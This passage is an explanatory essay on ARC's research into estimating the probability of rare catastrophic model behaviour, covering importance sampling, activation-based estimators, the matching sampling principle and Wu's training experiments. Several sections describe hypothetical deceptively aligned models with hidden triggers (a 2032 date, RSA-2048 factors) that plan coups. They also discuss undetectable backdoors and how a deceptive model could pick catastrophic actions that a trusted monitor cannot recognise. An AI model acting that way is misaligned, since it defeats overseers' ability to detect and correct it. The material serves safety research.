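That was a fairly easy test. The set contained 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, and a random split puts versions of the same request on both sides. The values in the larger part also came from importance sampling, so an error common to both parts would not have shown up. Both forecasts assume that new queries come from the same distribution as the sample. Like GLD, they cannot account for a rare cluster of triggers missing from the sample.

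## When no triggering input can be found

Forecasting the worst of many queries requires a sample in which some queries already come close to producing the behaviour. Importance sampling requires at least one input that triggers it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) argues that the most dangerous behaviours may offer neither, and that researchers should look for methods that work from a network's internal structure. The argument has four premises:

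1. A search-based estimate is zero if the search finds no triggering input.
2. Some networks have triggers that no feasible search will find.
3. The structure of such a network can still carry evidence about how likely the behaviour is.
4. Estimates that use this evidence can be accurate enough to tell a dangerous model from a safe one.

The case that search can fail is strong. There is much less support for the claim that something else will work.

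### What a failed search tells us

The first premise follows from how importance sampling works. Wu and Hilton point out that importance sampling is at least as hard as finding bad inputs for adversarial training.

A guided search is more likely to find a trigger than naive sampling, but its failure is weaker evidence that the probability is small. With naive sampling, n runs without a hit still give the upper bound of about 3/n. With n independent draws from a fixed proposal, the bound becomes 3W/n, where W is the largest importance weight that any input can have. In the earlier example of a position with two possible tokens, reweighting allowed a factor of up to 1.64. Over 30 such positions, W is about 2.7 million, so 65,536 draws without a hit give an upper bound of about 125, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

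### Triggers that are out of reach

SHA-256 is a standard hash function that turns any input into 256 bits with no detectable pattern. Wu and Hilton imagine a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, where the target behaviour is producing one particular hash. Finding an input that produces it would take around 10⁷⁷ attempts. Gradients don't help, because changing the input slightly gives an unrelated hash. But if we treat the hash as random, we can estimate the probability without any search, as 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷.

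The accuracy of this estimate depends on how many inputs are possible. If the input is 512 random bits, about 10⁷⁷ inputs produce each hash, and the estimate should be almost exact. If it is only 100 random bits, there are about 10³⁰ possible inputs, far fewer than the number of possible hashes, so nearly every target hash has a true probability of exactly zero. The estimate is then right only on average over the possible targets.

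A probability of 10⁻⁷⁷ is no danger, so the example mainly shows that estimating the probability of an output is a different problem from finding an input that triggers it. Hilton gives a more worrying example, a model that works out the current year from its input and behaves normally unless the year is 2032. Testers could change the dates on the newspaper articles they show it, but a capable model might notice that other details, such as the president's name, don't fit. ARC uses the term "deceptively aligned" for a malign system that pretends to be benign in this way.

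Both examples are artificial, and the triggers of real models may be much easier to find. Hilton thinks search-based methods could be useful even if they fail in the worst case, and they ranked first on the benchmark after the fitted correction. Wu cites cryptographic work on how to plant backdoors in classifiers so that no efficient test can detect them. So, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient search method can work on every network. We can't tell from these constructions how often ordinary training produces triggers that are this hard to find.

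### Estimating what nobody can compute

Hilton suggests that the internal evidence in the 2032 example might be three neurons, one that detects the president's name and two that detect other details. The model would misbehave when all three are active. Testers might not know any input that activates all three, but they could still measure how often each one is active and multiply the three frequencies. If each is active on one input in 1,000, the estimate is 10⁻⁹.

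A general objection is that the problem is computationally intractable. ARC concedes that accurately estimating the average output of an arbitrary efficient function is at least NP-hard, which means that a fast method would also solve a large class of problems that most computer scientists believe have no fast solution. Its reply is that a reasonable guess may be possible where a guarantee of accuracy is not. The post illustrates this with 3-SAT formulas, which combine conditions (called clauses) on true/false variables:

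(x₁ or not x₃ or x₄) and (not x₂ or x₃ or not x₅) and (x₂ or not x₄ or x₅).

Each clause fails on one in eight settings of the variables. Treating the clauses as independent gives a probability of (7/8)³, or 67%, that all three hold. The true probability is 62.5% (20 of the 32 settings). The estimate is a little too high because no setting makes two of these clauses fail at once.

For large formulas the exact answer is out of reach in general, but noticing structure can improve the guess a lot. Take 100 random clauses over 20 variables, each with three different variables and no "not". Independence gives 1.6 × 10⁻⁶. However, a setting in which most variables are true tends to satisfy all these clauses together. ARC suggests treating the clauses as independent only among settings with the same number of true variables. This raises the estimate to 2.1%, which is the exact average over random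 formulas of this kind. (The post's formula for this step gives the chance that all three parts of a clause are true, when one is enough. The figure here uses the correct chance.)

The post also gives a harder example, due to Eric Neyman. A function on N possible inputs is equally likely to be 0 everywhere or to be 1 on a single input, and no fast algorithm can determine which. The true probability of a 1 is either 0 or 1/N, so 1/(2N) is a reasonable estimate. But a model restricted to activations that some input produces cannot give this estimate without including the triggering input, which nobody can find. This example is one of ARC's reasons for tracking quantities such as moments instead.

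The example also creates a difficulty for the fourth premise. The estimate 1/(2N) is a sensible guess, but it is the same for the function with a trigger and the function without one, so it can't help us decide which of the two to deploy.

### Telling a dangerous model from a safe one

ARC answers that a dangerous model differs from a safe one in more than a single hidden input. Even a deceptive model that is very good at recognising tests will probably misclassify one as a real opportunity now and then, while a benign model would almost never produce a complex catastrophic plan by accident. Suppose the probabilities are 10⁻¹² for the deceptive model and 10⁻³⁰ for the benign one. An estimator that is wrong by up to a factor of a million in either direction would still give at least 10⁻¹⁸ for the deceptive model and at most 10⁻²⁴ for the benign one.

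That is harder than it sounds, because presuming independence can easily produce larger errors. Suppose the deceptive model acts only when ten clues all point to a real opportunity. Each clue appears on one input in 1,000, but all ten appear together on one input in 10¹² because they have a common cause. An estimator that doesn't account for the common cause gives 10⁻³⁰, the same figure as for the benign model. An estimator can also make the opposite error. If a model would invent fake weapon instructions for a novel but never give real ones, an estimator that doesn't account for the connection between "fiction" and "fake" would report a danger that doesn't exist.

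All of this also requires a reliable detector of catastrophic outputs, which nobody knows how to build. ARC's default plan is to have a weaker, trusted model examine each proposed action. The trusted model would get extra time, could question the stronger model and run experiments, and would flag anything it did not understand. The detector can miss most catastrophes and still be useful. If it catches one in a million, the estimate is a million times too low, but it may still be possible to distinguish a deceptive model from a benign one.

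This approach can fail in two ways. First, if the detector has no chance of recognising certain catastrophic actions, and the stronger model can tell which ones, a deceptive model can take only those actions and appear benign. Second, if a benign model sets off false alarms more often than a deceptive model makes mistakes, the estimates cannot distinguish the two. With the numbers above, a rate of one false alarm per billion outputs would be far too high. ARC hopes eventually to check whether an output looks safe for the usual reasons or because the model chose it to look safe. In its 2024 post, ARC gave this problem lower priority because it thought the estimation methods were more likely to fail.

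### Choosing the inputs

The input distribution used for an estimate must also include the trigger. Wu and Hilton propose one "wide enough" to give every possible deployment input some probability. A uniform distribution over all strings would do that, but ARC acknowledges that the triggers in it may be highly unrealistic and that we may learn little from them about the ones a model will receive in practice.

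A former ARC researcher, in a critical post on LessWrong, doubts that testers could do much better. The researcher argues that it is hard to describe a complex distribution in which every sample looks realistic, and even harder to predict that a model might misbehave somewhere in it without being able to point to an instance.

The post also repeats an example from Paul Christiano, in which a model behaves well until its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a factoring challenge, and then attempts a coup. The factors are easy to check but extremely hard to find. If a tester draws a random 1,024-bit number for the input, the chance that it is one of the two factors is about 10⁻³⁰⁸. Even a perfect estimator would report a negligible risk under that distribution, and training to reduce a risk that small would have no noticeable effect.

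ARC responds by allowing distributions that nobody can sample from. Hilton's example is "all inputs that hash to a long string of zeros", which defines a set precisely even though nobody can produce a member of it. Similarly, a tester could specify prompts that contain the correct factors of RSA-2048. An estimator that could handle this distribution without samples would show that the model nearly always misbehaves on it. But no such estimator exists, and the tester would first have to think of this cue.

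Ordinary deployment poses a different difficulty because the properties that trigger misbehavior may be correlated across prompts. The former ARC researcher imagines a model that misbehaves when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, where each property appears in 2 of every 10,000 prompts. Assuming the properties are independent gives an estimated probability of misbehavior of 8 × 10⁻¹². If they always occur together, the true probability is 2 × 10⁻⁴, which is 25 million times higher. The correlation depends on what people write, so no analysis of the network alone is guaranteed to reveal it.

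### Knowing as much as the model

ARC aims for estimates that account for everything the model has learned, and accepts that some will still be inaccurate. If training has encoded a correlation between untrue and unkind prompts in the weights, the estimate should reflect it. The estimate may miss a correlation that is not in the weights, because the model cannot use it either.

Wu explains how observing training might make the problem tractable. Finding the structure in a network may be infeasible in general, because someone can scramble a circuit so thoroughly that its origins no longer show. But developers can observe the whole training process, so an explanation of the network could start empty, when the weights are random, and grow with each small update. If training inserted a backdoor, some step would have to create it, and the explanation could record it then. The explanation could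 ignore the parts of the network that training left alone, since the model probably has no strategy that depends on their exact behaviour.

Wu writes that these methods can be used against worst-case failures only if this is possible. It would not help an auditor who receives only the finished weights.

The former ARC researcher finds the standard itself unclear: "I tried very hard to understand what ARC means by this concept." What a model knows could mean the probabilities that training has implicitly built into its weights, but the researcher could not make that precise after a year at ARC. It could also mean an actual estimate, such as a scheming model's estimate of how likely its signal is to appear. Extracting that estimate would be valuable, but doing so is an older problem called eliciting latent knowledge, in which researchers try to find out what a model believes when it might not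 say so. The relevant information would be in the single run where the model makes its plan, and propagating distributions through the network would not obviously help to find it.

The biggest concern in the post is that useful estimates may be impossible. Its example is the probability that ChatGPT, given ten random dictionary words, writes at least 100 words and ends with "I want to kill you". The post identifies no way to add up all the unlikely stories that could end like that.

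Calculating this from the weights does look hopeless at present. But the example is not as hard for sampling as the post suggests. With access to the model's token probabilities, we could adapt the trick that Yang and colleagues used to get their reference values. At each point after about 95 words of an ordinary response, we would add the probability that the response continues with this sentence and then ends. A few unusually dark stories might dominate the sum, so the estimate could still be noisy. If the model can also search the web, as the post goes on to suppose, the answer depends on what it finds there, so we would need to run the model with a realistic web.

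The post does call it promising to use estimates as a training signal, preferably with much simpler tools than ARC has in mind. The only results it assesses are quadratic logit decomposition, which it counts as a negative result, and a mathematical result in a toy setting that its author contributed to heavily. It does not discuss the 2026 experiments in which cumulant propagation beat sampling on rare events in random networks.

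### The matching sampling principle

In 2025, ARC adopted a more concrete goal. Its matching sampling principle is the conjecture that, given a suitable explanation of the network's structure, a calculation from that structure can estimate whatever random sampling can, and at least as well.

Let M be a network with weights θ, which takes a context c and a random input x. In ARC's statement, every architecture has an estimator G, and every choice of θ has an explanation π whose length is at most a constant times that of θ. For every tolerance ε, the estimator must take no longer than about 1/ε² runs of the network, and its error must satisfy

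E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × E_c[Var_x(M(c, x))].

The right-hand side is the average squared error of naive sampling with 1/ε² runs. The context is included so that the explanation can't simply contain the answer. The estimator has to handle many related questions, and there are too many answers to write down.

The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a term that ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, a mechanistic estimator may not assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a network has 20-bit inputs, and a crude structural argument gives an estimate of 0 for the average output. If 100 tested inputs all give 1, naive sampling estimates an average of 1. A mechanistic estimator gives 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001, until the explanation includes a reason for the other inputs to behave the same way.

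ARC's intuition is that any difference too large to be chance has a cause, which the explanation can describe. Suppose a circuit outputs 1 on 49% of inputs instead of the expected 50%. Sampling needs about 10,000 runs to detect this. If, according to the explanation, only the first ten input bits affect the output, the estimator can check all 1,024 combinations and get the exact answer. With time for only 512 runs, it would do just slightly better than sampling, which is why the principle is only that the estimator can match sampling.

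For rare events, though, matching sampling is a very weak guarantee. If the output is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, an estimate from n samples has a squared error of about p/n. An estimate of zero has a squared error of p², which is smaller whenever p is below 1/n. So in the range where sampling fails, an estimator that always returned zero would meet the accuracy requirement. ARC hopes that an estimator which matches sampling on every network will do far better on highly structured ones, such as trained models, but the principle does not imply this.

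It also implies only that an explanation exists. ARC's "train and explain" version adds that an algorithm can find it. For any training algorithm that turns random bits into weights, there should be an explaining algorithm that turns the same bits into an explanation in comparable time. If the two took equally long, the total time would double, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe.

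So far, the evidence comes from simple settings. In 2025, ARC reported an algorithm for the probability that a random vector lies on the positive side of k random planes. It builds a polynomial approximation one plane at a time, then computes the polynomial's average exactly. Hilton showed its error falling slightly faster than sampling error, but the comparison equated one polynomial term with one sample, although a term takes more computation. Similar algorithms work for random 3-SAT formulas and for a matrix quantity called the permanent. For wide random networks, there is now a proof for cumulant propagation, with the restrictions described earlier.

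In 2025, ARC had come closest to handling trained networks in the case of a network with one very wide hidden layer, where only the second set of weights is trained. The explanation for such a network would list the coefficients of a polynomial that approximates it. ARC believed it could learn these coefficients during training, but it had only partly solved how to compute the answer from them. One idea for the general case is to find an estimator that works on every network with no shorter description, and to use a compressed version of any other network as its explanation. ARC is unsure whether training leaves enough time to find the compressed version.

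### Training against an estimate

A developer who can estimate a rare probability might also be able to reduce it. In ARC's scheme, one process adjusts the input distribution to raise the estimated probability of catastrophe, while another adjusts the model to lower it.

Training a model to lower an importance sampling estimate is essentially adversarial training, as Wu and Hilton explain. The estimate is a weighted sum over the triggering inputs that the search found, so lowering it means training the model to behave differently on those inputs, which can't be done if the search found none.

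An estimator that models activations can provide a signal without any triggering input. In Gaussian Logit Difference, for example, every ordinary sample affects the estimate. ARC describes a more ambitious version for covariance propagation, in which an attacker chooses the mean and covariance of a normal distribution over inputs to maximize the estimated probability, and the developer trains the model to lower it. Latent adversarial training, an existing method that Wu and Hilton compare with theirs, also needs no triggering input, because it searches for harmful changes to the activations.

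Training could lower the estimate without lowering the true probability, a risk the former ARC researcher also warns about. This could easily happen with the earlier mixture of margins, where a cluster containing one input in 10,000 causes nearly all the failures. If training moves the main group's mean from −8 to −9 but does not change the cluster, the Gaussian estimate falls by a factor of about 5,000 while the true probability stays at 1.3 × 10⁻⁷. Adversarial training has a similar weakness, since it can fix the triggers it finds and miss the rest, but at least each trigger it fixes was a real failure.

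### Wu's training experiments

Wu's 2025 thesis tests whether a calculated estimate of ordinary accuracy, rather than of a rare event's probability, can be a useful training signal. Measured accuracy, like the measured frequency of a rare event, has zero gradient, because a classifier is either right or wrong on a given input and a tiny change to the weights almost never changes which. Developers usually train on cross-entropy instead, which rewards the model for giving the correct answer a high probability, but the network with the lowest cross-entropy need not be the most accurate.

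The task was to identify which of n numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution was the second largest. The classifiers were recurrent networks that processed one number at a time and had d hidden units and fewer than 100 weights.

For n = 3, Wu could compute the accuracy exactly. A ReLU network is linear within each region where the same units are active, and here every region is a cone with its tip at the origin. Each cone cuts out a polygon on a sphere centered at the origin, and the polygon's share of the sphere's surface is the probability of the region. The polygon's area can be calculated from its angles. For the cone where all three inputs are positive, the polygon is a triangle with three right angles, so its share is (3π/2 − π)/(4π) = 1/8, as expected for one of eight equal octants.

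With n = 3 and d = 3, Wu first trained a network on cross-entropy to an accuracy of 83.8%. Further training on the exact accuracy raised this by 1.58 percentage points, to 85.4%. The best sampling-based alternative, which replaces the yes/no result with a steep but smooth curve, gained 0.93 points. But training on the exact accuracy was unstable, and soon after the peak the network's accuracy dropped to 83.1%, below where it had started.

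Larger networks have too many regions for the exact method. With n = 8 and d = 6, it would have to add up to 1.6 × 10¹⁶ cases together. Wu's approximate method models the inputs in each region as normally distributed. It splits a region in two whenever a ReLU could be on or off, updates the mean and covariance of each half, and keeps only the 10,000 most probable regions.

Wu tested this on 16 network sizes, with n from 4 to 8 and d from 3 to 6. For each size, he trained five networks on cross-entropy, then continued training the most accurate one on each objective. The approximate method usually improved on cross-entropy, but the smooth sampling-based alternative was usually better still. Wu calls the results the first compelling example of such estimators prevailing over traditional methods. This is true if the comparison is with cross-entropy, the standard choice, but not with sampling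 in general.

The method also relies on the correct answer in this task being determined by simple linear comparisons between the inputs. It worked best with n = 4 and d = 3, but even then its estimate of the accuracy was consistently many percentage points too low. The estimate still rose and fell with the true accuracy during training, which was enough to improve the network.
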